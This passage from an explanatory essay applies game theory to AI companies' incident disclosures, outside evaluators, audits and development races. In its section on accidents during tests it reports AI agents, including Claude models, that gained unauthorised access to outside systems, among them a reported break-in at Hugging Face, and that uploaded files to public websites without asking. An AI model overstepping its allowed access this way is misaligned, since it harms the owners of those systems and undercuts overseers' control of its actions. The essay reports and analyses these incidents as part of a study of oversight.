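A closed group could make sharing easier in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bad publicity is less likely if only members see a finding, and members can stop sharing with a company that never contributes. But outsiders can see only the agreement, not the contributions. A dated log of who reported what would help a lot in telling the games apart. If members tended to hold back flaws that another member was likely to report, that would fit Hawk-Dove, and if each company's reports rose and fell with the others', that would fit a Stag Hunt or reciprocity. Without such a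 log, the Forum's agreement is evidence that the companies were willing to promise to share, but it is weak evidence about which game they are in.

### Accidents during tests

In 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had reached outside systems or otherwise gone beyond their limits during training or tests.

| Who disclosed | When | What came first |
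|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | Summer 2026 | Hugging Face's own disclosure of the attack |
| Anthropic, on three cases | 30 July 2026 | A review prompted by the Hugging Face incident |
| Google, on a case from May | September 2026 | A press report |
| OpenAI, on six more incidents | 16 September 2026 | Two months of public scrutiny |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*.

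*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports the disclosure that comes closest to being unprompted. Most of the six incidents were less serious, such as models uploading files to public websites without asking. The earliest dated from the previous October.

The Hugging Face incident may have changed every company's payoffs at once, by drawing in reporters and regulators who were likely to find out about other cases. Companies may have disclosed for that reason, even though the order of events looks like a Stag Hunt. Suppose disclosing an accident lowers a company's payoff by 2 and having someone else expose it lowers the payoff by 10. The company should then disclose whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%, whatever its rivals do. A company whose agents have broken into somebody else's system has particular reason to think the chance is that high,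 because the victim may speak first.

A company can disclose a finding late without having chosen to withhold it. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's cases went back to April, but Anthropic apparently found them only in its July review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that his company had been slower than he would have liked, which he attributed to the volume of activity logs and the need to work with the affected organisations. In the payoff tables, a company already has its finding and only has to choose what to do with it.

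GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI also told European Union authorities about the Hugging Face incident, and that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI concludes that the public learned of the year's incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators.

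OpenAI has since promised to publish safety incidents on a schedule that outsiders can check. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, any employee can now report a suspected incident for review. OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, though complex cases can take longer. If it keeps to this schedule while its rivals stay silent, Harmony or outside pressure would explain its conduct better than a Stag Hunt. A Stag Hunt or reciprocity would be more likely explanations if it stops because its rivals haven't followed.

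Counting disclosures won't be enough, because each company decides which incidents count and could publish every minor case promptly while holding back the one its rivals would learn most from. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, many of them from tests designed to provoke it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

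### Restraint that depends on a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the revised policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported at the time.

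The revision might look like a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt because Anthropic refuses to hold back alone, although those games are about what the rival chooses rather than who has the lead. To illustrate the difference, consider a constructed example based on the RAND model in which coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, and a company that pauses avoids an expected accident loss of 1.

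- A company far ahead loses 3 percentage points of its chance of coming first by pausing. That costs it 0.24, so it pauses whatever its rival does.
- A company level with its rival loses 25 percentage points. That costs it 2, so it keeps going whatever its rival does.

Two companies that are level are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If R is still 6, T is 7, P is 5 and S is 4. The company with the lead values everything as they do, but a table with two identical players can't represent its position, because neither player is ahead.

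If a rival level with Anthropic paused first, Anthropic's response could help show which game they were playing. Anthropic would be expected to pause too in a Stag Hunt and to continue in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. For now, the policy states what the company would do in circumstances that may not arise.

OpenAI, by contrast, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models in September 2026 until it was confident it had better safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable. It did not publicly make this conditional on its rivals pausing. Stopping alone is a poor choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so either OpenAI was not in one or it did not act on the game's payoffs. After a summer of incidents, another accident might have damaged OpenAI far more than its rivals, and harm that falls only on the careless company can turn a race into Harmony. Pressure from officials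 could also explain the pause, as could a belief that a few weeks would make little difference to OpenAI's position.

### A promise to match a promise

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Within hours, Altman pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems*.

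We would expect matching in a Stag Hunt, and from a company playing Tit for Tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. We would also expect it from a company that didn't want customers and regulators to think it was less careful than its rival. That company gets most of the benefit of a public promise immediately and bears most of the burden later, so what the companies did next is better evidence.

Anthropic acted first. In October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can redact only a few categories of information, fixed in advance. It also chose the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop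 AI from going rogue* points out.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research, one of the three, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" and may publicly explain the limits of its work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security and will choose which employees Apollo's team may speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

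In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and instead linked the agreements to the White House accord. Several AI companies signed that accord in late September, voluntarily committing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

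OpenAI partly matched Anthropic, which a table with only two choices can't show. Several games could account for this. A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma might grant just enough access to appear to keep its word. One in a Stag Hunt might start small until it saw how much access its rival really granted. A company that would have granted access anyway might have stricter rules simply because it had more to protect.

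We also can't attribute the November agreements to Anthropic's example, because the accord, the summer's incidents and the threat of lawsuits all came in between or just before. If one company later widened or narrowed its evaluators' access and the other soon did the same, with no new law or scandal to explain it, that would be evidence that each was responding to the other.

### Pressures from outside and inside the companies

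Competition law can change the payoffs from cooperation. According to SBS, Amodei has worried that cooperation between leading companies might break competition law. On 20 September, a group of paying subscribers filed an antitrust suit over the public agreement that followed his essay.

A constructed example shows why even a weak lawsuit could matter. In the Stag Hunt with T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, an expected legal cost of 1.5 to each company when both cooperate would lower R to 2.5 and turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. A cost of more than 2 would turn it into Deadlock.

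Pressure from employees can also push a company toward caution. The Information describes OpenAI as rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among its staff and others. We could lower the payoff for releasing early to reflect the risk of resignations, but that assumes the company has a single set of payoffs, which its managers merely adjust when employees complain.

The events of August 2025 make that assumption hard to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint exercise that month, but earlier in the month Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. A payoff table for that month would have to record Anthropic as both cooperating and defecting.

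One explanation is that different people made the two decisions. Safety researchers can gain better tests and a publication from working with a rival, while a company's lawyers and sales staff have other interests to protect. A cross-testing deal could then fail because one legal department was in Deadlock, even if the researchers on both sides were in Harmony. To decide whose payoffs belong in the table, we would need to know who could approve or block the deal.

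## Adding an overseer who can inspect

The players so far have been developers or countries, with nobody overseeing them. A government or auditor that can inspect their work and penalise them changes how much they gain by cutting safety.

In the developers' game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, releasing early gains a developer 1 whatever its rival does. Suppose an overseer always detects early releases and imposes a penalty of 1.5. T falls to 2.5 and P to 0.5, while R and S stay at 3 and 1. The game becomes Harmony, and both developers finish their tests. If the overseer detects early releases only half the time, the penalty must be more than 2, because the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught) must exceed the gain from releasing early.

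Both developers would welcome this overseer, since each gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 and neither incurs the penalty. In a Deadlock they would oppose it, just as they would reject a binding agreement to test. So a company's lobbying for or against effective oversight is some evidence about which game it is in, though the company could have other motives, such as hoping the rules will burden smaller rivals more.

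A penalty that is too small to deter both developers can still deter one. In a constructed example with payoffs T = 6, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, a developer gains 3 by releasing early alone but only 1 by joining a rival that has already done so. An expected penalty of 2 for releasing early lowers T to 4 and P to 0, which turns the game into Hawk-Dove. One developer would probably still cut its tests short to release early, and the other would not follow.

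### The inspection game

This overseer automatically catches violations at a fixed rate and at no cost. A real inspector has a limited budget and would rather not audit a company that is following the rules. The *inspection game* makes the inspector a player too. It has been applied to arms control, tax audits and pollution (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

Suppose the law requires a developer to run a test. A developer that skips it gains *m* if the inspector doesn't audit and loses *f* if the inspector does, because an audit always reveals the violation. The inspector loses *a* by auditing and *h* if a violation goes undetected. In a constructed example, *m* is 2, *f* is 8, *a* is 1 and *h* is 10. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

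| | Inspector audits | Inspector doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer runs the test** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer skips the test** | −8, −1 | 2, −10 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the inspector audits, the developer should run the test. But if the developer runs the test, the audit is wasted, so the inspector should stop auditing. The developer should then skip the test, which gives the inspector a reason to audit again.

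The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. Let y be the chance of an audit. The developer's average payoff is m(1 − y) − fy if it skips the test and 0 if it runs it. These are equal when y = m/(m + f), which is 2/10, or 20%. Now let x be the chance of a violation. The inspector's average payoff is −a if it audits and −hx if it doesn't. These are equal when x = a/h, which is 1/10, or 10%.

The formula for violations contains only the inspector's payoffs, and the formula for audits contains only the developer's. That has an odd consequence when a legislature doubles the fine:

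| Fine (f) | Audits | Violations | Violations that nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 16 | 11% | 10% | 8.9% |

The developer violates as often as before, and gets away with it slightly more often, because the inspector has relaxed.

### Whether penalties matter

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) concluded that, in general, penalties don't affect how often people break a rule, only how often somebody enforces it. His main example is a driver who decides whether to speed by estimating the chance of meeting the police, as if it were the chance of rain. Unlike the weather, the police respond to what drivers do, and they patrol less when drivers obey the speed limit. He calls the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the *Robinson Crusoe fallacy*, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint.

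Tsebelis applied the argument to regulated industries, and to rewards as well as fines. He accepted that a higher fine reduces violations at first. In the example, if the fine doubles while the inspector still audits 20% of the time, the developer can expect to lose 1.6 by skipping the test, so it stops skipping it. The inspector then finds nothing and cuts back on audits, and violations return. Tsebelis would reduce them permanently by changing the inspector's payoffs. If audits cost 0.5 instead of 1, violations fall from 10% to 5%. Violations also fall if the inspector cares more about missing them. If a violation does 100 of harm to the public but the inspector feels only 10 of it, violations are ten times as common as they would be if the inspector felt it all.

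His empirical support is thin. He cites a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin, which found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime, but this doesn't show that they have no effect. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt the game's payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending.

In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992), the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen argue that even when both sides move at once, Tsebelis's result holds only for small changes in payoffs and only if the available policies are discrete, such as auditing or not auditing.

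Two constructed variations on the example show how each limit can matter. In the first, the government pays developers for running the test. A payment of 1 leaves violations at 10% and halves the audit rate, as Tsebelis would expect. A payment of 3 is more than the developer could gain by skipping the test, so violations stop.

In the second version, the inspector can choose any level of auditing and does the cheapest audits first. At an audit rate of 20% the next audit costs 1, as before, but at 11% it costs 0.56. The inspector keeps adding audits until the next one costs as much as it is expected to save, which is 10 times the violation rate. With a fine of 8, audits are again at 20% and violations at 10%. Doubling the fine still reduces audits to 11%, but violations now fall to 5.6%, because cheap audits are worth doing even when violations are rare. This version seems more realistic,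 since most inspectors can do a quick check as well as a full audit.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) keeps the original payoffs but replaces the rational players with two populations whose members imitate whoever does better. In very large populations, violations and inspections rise and fall in endless cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour or the other. Violations are more likely to die out when penalties are either high or barely larger than the gain from a violation, and most likely to take over when penalties are moderate.

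Their most surprising result is for populations with very few inspectors, where penalties stop mattering and the outcome depends on how common violations are at the start. If the violation rate starts below the threshold a/h (10% in the example), inspecting isn't worthwhile. The inspectors all stop before violations have time to spread, so no one is still inspecting for them to imitate, and violations take over. If the rate starts above the threshold, all the inspectors soon inspect, and violations disappear. This is a warning against dismantling oversight just because violations are rare. The result is a weak forecast for AI, since there are few leading developers as well as few inspectors, and a government agency can start auditing again without another agency to copy.

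### An inspector who commits in advance

Everything above assumes that the inspector can't promise to keep auditing. Suppose instead that it announces a binding audit rate of 21%. The developer's expected payoff from skipping the test is now 0.79 × 2 − 0.21 × 8, or −0.1, so it runs the test every time. The inspector's expected loss is 0.21, all from audits. In the mixed equilibrium it was 1, with 0.2 from audits and 0.8 from undetected violations.

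A committed inspector can deter violations with any inspection rate above 20%, and raising the fine to 16 lowers that threshold to 11%. A higher fine therefore lets a committed inspector inspect less often, but it leaves an uncommitted one no better off overall.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen made this objection too, pointing out that Tsebelis's result fails when the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had claimed that it holds when the players move in turn, because police who patrolled more than the equilibrium rate would see the public obey and then want to patrol less. But an inspector who has truly committed to a patrol rate can't lower it, even if they would want to. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, consider this kind of leadership a natural fit for inspection.

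Commitment is hard because it requires paying for audits that find nothing. After several years without violations, a legislature may cut the inspectorate's budget because it has no results to show. A law that sets a minimum audit rate would help, as would choosing the companies to audit by public lottery. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) studies a version of the game in which the inspector moves first, and reaches the surprising result stated in its title.

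The timing of audits matters as well as their number. In von Stengel's model, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the other player can count the visits. Suppose an auditor may visit a developer once a year, in either half, and the payoffs are those of the example. If the visit comes in the first half, the developer can safely skip a test in the second. Let p be the chance of a first-half visit:

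- Skipping the test in the first half brings 2(1 − p) − 8p, or 2 − 10p.
- Waiting, and skipping it later only if the auditor has already been, brings 2p.

These are equal when p is one sixth. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can commit to such a schedule, the other player obeys as long as an inspection remains. In this example, the developer would break the rule only after an early visit, which would happen in one year in six.

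### Developers who punish or reward each other

Without a government, developers might try to police each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added this kind of policing to their model of a race to a finishing line, in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

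A *punisher* in this model is always safe. When its rival has been unsafe, it slows the rival down in later rounds, which also slows the punisher. In practice, a punisher might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with the offender. A *rewarder* is also always safe, and gives up some speed to help a safe rival go faster, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff.

The earlier payoffs, with a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, show why punishment can work. At a setback risk of 60%, two safe developers get 51 each per round and two unsafe ones get 30.8, yet unsafe development spreads because an unsafe developer gets 61 against a safe one. Suppose punishment completely stops both sides. The punisher then gets −1, since it still pays for its precautions, and the unsafe developer gets 0. Against an even mix of punishers and unsafe developers, a punisher averages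 25 and an unsafe developer 15.4, so safe development spreads.

If the prize is large, punishment this severe eliminates the dilemma zone, and safety spreads at any setback risk above 33%, instead of only above 78%. Han and colleagues point out that punishment in ordinary cooperation games works only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher. In the race, punishment can work even when both lose the same amount of speed, because stopping the rival keeps it from winning the prize.

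Punishment that slows the punisher a little and the target a lot can make safe development spread even when developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. Suppose the setback risk is only 20%, so that unsafe developers do better as a group (61.6 each) than safe ones (51). If punishing reduces the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the target's from 1.5 to 0.5, the punisher wins the race and safe development spreads. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but a government that also counted harm to the public might prefer this outcome.

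Rewards didn't cause over-regulation in the model, and they reduced unsafe development when the recipient gained much more speed than the helper lost. In one case Han and colleagues examine, a rewarder gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a rival's. By their formula, rewarders then tend to displace unsafe developers at any setback risk above 44%. Safe developers that accept help without giving any do even better than rewarders, so rewarders soon become rare, but only after they have helped safe development spread. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the better choice when nobody knows the risk, and punishment when it is clearly high.

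Both methods assume that developers can see whether a rival acted safely in the last round. The model also leaves out punishers who act in bad faith, although Han and colleagues mention that a company could sabotage a rival just to get ahead.

### Voluntary promises backed by punishment

Punishing everyone who takes risks requires somebody to know when the risks are too high. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tries to avoid this by letting developers choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before a race, two developers can sign an agreement to be safe. If both sign and one cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes the cheat by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to sign is not punished for being unsafe.

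It may seem that everyone would refuse. But in the main version of the model, developers willing to sign are safe only with others who sign, and are unsafe with those who refuse. A refuser therefore can't exploit them. Ignoring cheats and the small cost of signing, the payoffs per round are:

| Setback risk | Two signers | Signer and refuser | Two refusers | What does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
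| 20% | 51 each | 61.6 each | 61.6 each | Refusing |
| 60% | 51 each | 30.8 each | 30.8 each | Signing |

Developers benefit from signing whenever two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones, and no regulator needs to estimate the risk. In the simulations, developers who honestly refused to sign dominated when the risk was low, those who signed and punished cheats dominated at intermediate risks, and those who were safe without any agreement dominated when it was high. An outside institution that punished only broken promises produced similar results. Weaker punishment made safety in the dilemma zone worse, and when punishing was inefficient, some developers signed and then cheated.

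This scheme is attractive if the main danger is to the developers themselves. It is much less attractive if an accident would harm the public, because two companies could honestly refuse to sign and then take risks with other people's safety. The scheme spares the regulator from estimating the danger, but the companies that estimate it instead can be wrong and may have reasons to be optimistic.

### Auditors with incentives of their own

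An inspector who suffers h from every missed violation has a reason to look for violations, but a private auditor may not. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem in a *regulatory market*. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed this arrangement, in which governments set safety targets and require AI companies to hire licensed private regulators to check compliance.

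Each private regulator in the model decides whether to be thorough or lax. Being thorough costs it 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax regulator catches nobody. Companies see which kind they face before deciding whether to be safe. The government can't tell the two kinds apart directly, so it has to base payment on what comes to light. Bova and colleagues compare two schemes:

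- A *bounty* pays the regulator only for catching an unsafe company.
- A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed.

With a payment of 1.2, the regulators' payoffs are:

| What companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
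| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because in the dilemma zone companies do best by adapting to their regulator. They become safe when the regulator is thorough, so a thorough regulator paid by bounty catches nobody and loses 1. A bounty of 2 would make being thorough profitable if companies were always unsafe, but raising the bounty doesn't help here because the regulator would still catch nobody. Under the vigilant scheme, a regulator keeps its payment only if it is thorough. If lax regulators catch nobody, any payment larger than the extra cost of being thorough is enough.

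In the inspection game, giving an inspector 10 points for catching a violation has the same effect as deducting 10 for missing one. If each audit deducts 1 point, the violation rate is 10% either way. The difference matters in the regulatory market because the regulator moves first, and if it deters violations, it has none to catch and earns no reward for catching them.

Under the vigilant scheme, if companies become safe out of habit, lax regulators earn more than thorough ones (1.2 against 0.2 in the table), so standards slip and unsafe behaviour can return. Generous payments or very high detection rates can also slow companies down where the risk is low. Most importantly, the government needs some other way to discover what the regulators missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the market as an addition to government monitoring. Their model matches each company with a regulator,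 which leaves out the danger that companies will shop around for a lax one.

### Testing agreements, Illinois's audits and the White House accord

To compare these models with real oversight of AI companies, we need to know who inspects, what the inspectors can see and what happens after a failure.

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after release. Its inspectors work for the government, so they don't depend on the companies for business. Testing a model directly shows how it behaves but may not reveal which tests the company skipped. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute planned to give the companies feedback rather than decide whether they could release a model.

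Frequent testing can make up for a small penalty. If testers examine every major model and detect half of all violations, a loss of just over 2 is enough to deter a company that would gain 2. But a voluntary agreement may not impose even that loss, and a company that expects bad results can stop taking part.

Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. A fixed yearly audit would largely solve the commitment problem, because nobody could cancel next year's audit just because this year's found nothing. Its effect would then depend on how much the auditor can see. With the payoffs of the inspection game, a yearly audit with only a 15% chance of revealing a skipped test is no better than a perfect audit that takes place 15% of the time, and both fall short of the 20% needed. Auditors who can examine records for the whole year would also avoid the problem of companies behaving well only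 until the visit.

The regulatory market is a reason to examine who chooses and pays the auditors in Illinois, and what an auditor loses if someone later discovers a violation it missed. The start date also matters, because a company deciding in late 2026 whether to cut its tests short faces no audit under SB 315 for more than a year.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An outside auditor could see a great deal, and so may the evaluators now working inside Anthropic, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

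In the inspection game, that means f is close to zero. If a failed audit only forces the company to run the test after all, the audit rate needed, m/(m + f), is 100%. If the company can ignore the result and keep its gain, no audit rate is high enough. Bad publicity, angry customers or the threat of legislation could still make f substantial, but only if people outside the company learn what the auditor found.

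The accord most resembles the voluntary commitments modelled by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, but it lacks the punishment that made those commitments work. To add it, the government or the other signatories would have to give worse treatment to a company that broke its promise than to one that never signed.

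## Which assumptions can be relaxed

Changing one assumption changed the result in several of these games. When a third developer joined a market for two, one of the three finished its tests. Another game changed from a Stag Hunt to Harmony when only careless companies bore the losses from accidents. In *robustness analysis*, a modeller checks for such changes systematically by varying the assumptions, usually one at a time, and seeing whether the main result still holds.

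### Agreement between false models

The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for this in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that no model of an ecosystem can be general, realistic and precise at once, so biologists have to simplify. They then can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trusting a result more if they all lead to it.

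Michael Weisberg turned the idea into a procedure in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). The modeller collects several models of a phenomenon and checks whether they share a result. She then looks for the common structure that produces it, works out what that structure stands for in the world, and searches for conditions under which the structure would not produce the result. She can then claim that, other things being equal, the result will follow wherever the structure exists. For example, in many models of predators and prey, a poison that kills both at the same rate leaves prey as a larger share of the animals, because the surviving prey have fewer predators and the surviving predators don't have more food to make up for their losses.

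In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the causes a modeller cares about, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics solvable. In one group of economic models, for example, industry concentrates in a single region because of the savings from large factories and the cost of transport. To avoid modelling a transport industry, economists assumed that part of every shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg. If industry no longer concentrated under a different model of transport, the original result would have depended partly on the melting assumption.

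In *Buyer beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova object that such models share a core of substantial assumptions, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Modellers also tend to replace one false assumption with another, and can rarely get rid of them all. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova think robustness analysis can help people discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them.

Kuorikoski and colleagues replied in 2012 that the core is supposed to stay the same, because the purpose is to find out whether a result follows from the core or from the mathematical conveniences around it. Only the conveniences need to be independent of each other for this test, and evidence for the core has to come from observation. This is a good defence of the method, but it concedes much of the critics' point. If ten models all assume that a careless developer moves faster, their agreement is no evidence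 that real careless developers do.

The lesson to test is that each developer can gain by cutting safety, even though all would be better off if none did. It fails if a developer gains nothing by cutting safety, or if the developers would be no better off when none did. In models with many levels of safety, "cutting safety" means choosing a lower level than the developers would choose together.

### More firms and a fixed pool of resources

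*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows any number of firms. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of doom rises.

A constructed example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe is the fraction of its budget spent on safety. A firm gets 1 if it wins with a safe AGI and 0 otherwise. With two equal firms, spending 1% more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5%. With five, the increase is about 0.8%, because the firm's own spending is a smaller part of the total. In equilibrium,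 each firm spends a fraction (N − 1)/(2N − 1) of its budget on speed, where N is the number of firms.

| Firms | Spent on speed, from a pool of 90 | Chance that the winner's AGI is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 33% |
| 3 | 36 | 40% |
| 5 | 40 | 44% |

In every row, the firms would do better if they all cut their spending on speed by the same proportion, because their chances of winning would stay the same and the winner's AGI would be safer. So the firms still spend too much on speed, and in this example the problem gets worse with more firms.

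Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

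The same thing happened in the superintelligence game when the chance of catastrophe was 20%. A side that built alone lost 10 on average, but if its rival built, building too reduced its expected loss from 26 to 18. The game was then a Stag Hunt, in which cutting safety benefits a side only if the other side does it too.

The number of firms also affects whether limits on resources help. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work while also developing faster. A government that restricted computing power in such a market could make AGI more dangerous when it arrived.

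Their advice about commitments may be less robust. They expect competitors to slow down if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model of racing AI labs, how rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by one lab depends on the number of labs and on the size of the winner's prize relative to what each surviving lab keeps, win or lose. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the other two slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps, and with four, the prize must be more than eight times that amount. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

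### Choosing any level of safety

Caution is a matter of degree, since a real developer can run most of its tests or rush through all of them. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets each player choose how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but they may take it past an unknown threshold, in which case every player suffers a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions that any player chooses.

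A player who is stricter than a rival does better by loosening its restrictions to match, because this improves its chance of winning and adds no danger beyond what the rival has already created. So in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if one wants to win far more than the others do. The player who values the prize most determines how strict an equilibrium can be, and the more cautious players follow because staying stricter would not reduce the danger.

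In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, and winning is worth only a tenth as much as a catastrophe costs. How dangerous the race becomes depends on how much a small advantage counts:

- If a technology that is 5% stronger beats a single rival 54% of the time, the safest equilibrium for two players has a 7% chance of catastrophe.
- If it wins 81% of the time, the chance of catastrophe is 42%.

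With the catastrophe worth −1 and the prize 0.1, each player's expected payoff in the second case is −0.39. It would be about 0.05 if both kept the risk close to zero with equal restrictions. The lesson still holds in an extreme form, since the players take a huge risk for a prize they don't value very much. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium in Polborn's model, because a player who holds back alone falls behind without making anyone safer.

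Polborn found, however, that the risk is highest with two players, as long as the gain from winning is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. In the 42% example, his formula gives a risk of 32% for five players. But the formula only ensures that no player would gain from a small change in its restrictions. At a risk of 32%, one of the five would still gain by making its technology 5% stronger. When larger changes are also checked, the safest equilibrium has a risk of about 38%. More players still reduce the danger in this example, but by much less than the formula implies.

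This is the opposite of what happened when firms divided a fixed pool of resources. There, a firm's carelessness matters only if it wins, and a firm with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about its own safety. In Polborn's model, a careless player can cause a catastrophe even if it would have lost the contest. More rivals don't make that catastrophe any less final for the player, but they do make a small increase in strength less likely to win the prize, so the player has less reason to be careless. We therefore can't say whether adding a developer makes a race more dangerous until we know whether a losing developer's system can cause a disaster.

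Gan also replaces the two choices with a continuous one, in which each lab decides what share of its computing power to put into capability research. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates, and assume a 75% chance of catastrophe when three labs race.

| | Share put into research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
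| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that considers one more month of delay counts only its own share of the reduction in danger, which is a third if there are three labs. It also worries that the delay will lower its chance of winning. A shared rule delays all the labs together, so the whole reduction counts and their chances of winning stay the same.

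The lesson holds with either difference alone, but the very fast race occurs only with both. When Gan makes the prize independent of speed, three labs still put 0.33% of their computing power into research, more than five times the share under the common rule, and the chance of catastrophe is 12% instead of 6%. When the labs compete for the prize but each counts all the danger from its own research, they put in 3.1% and the chance of catastrophe is 33%.

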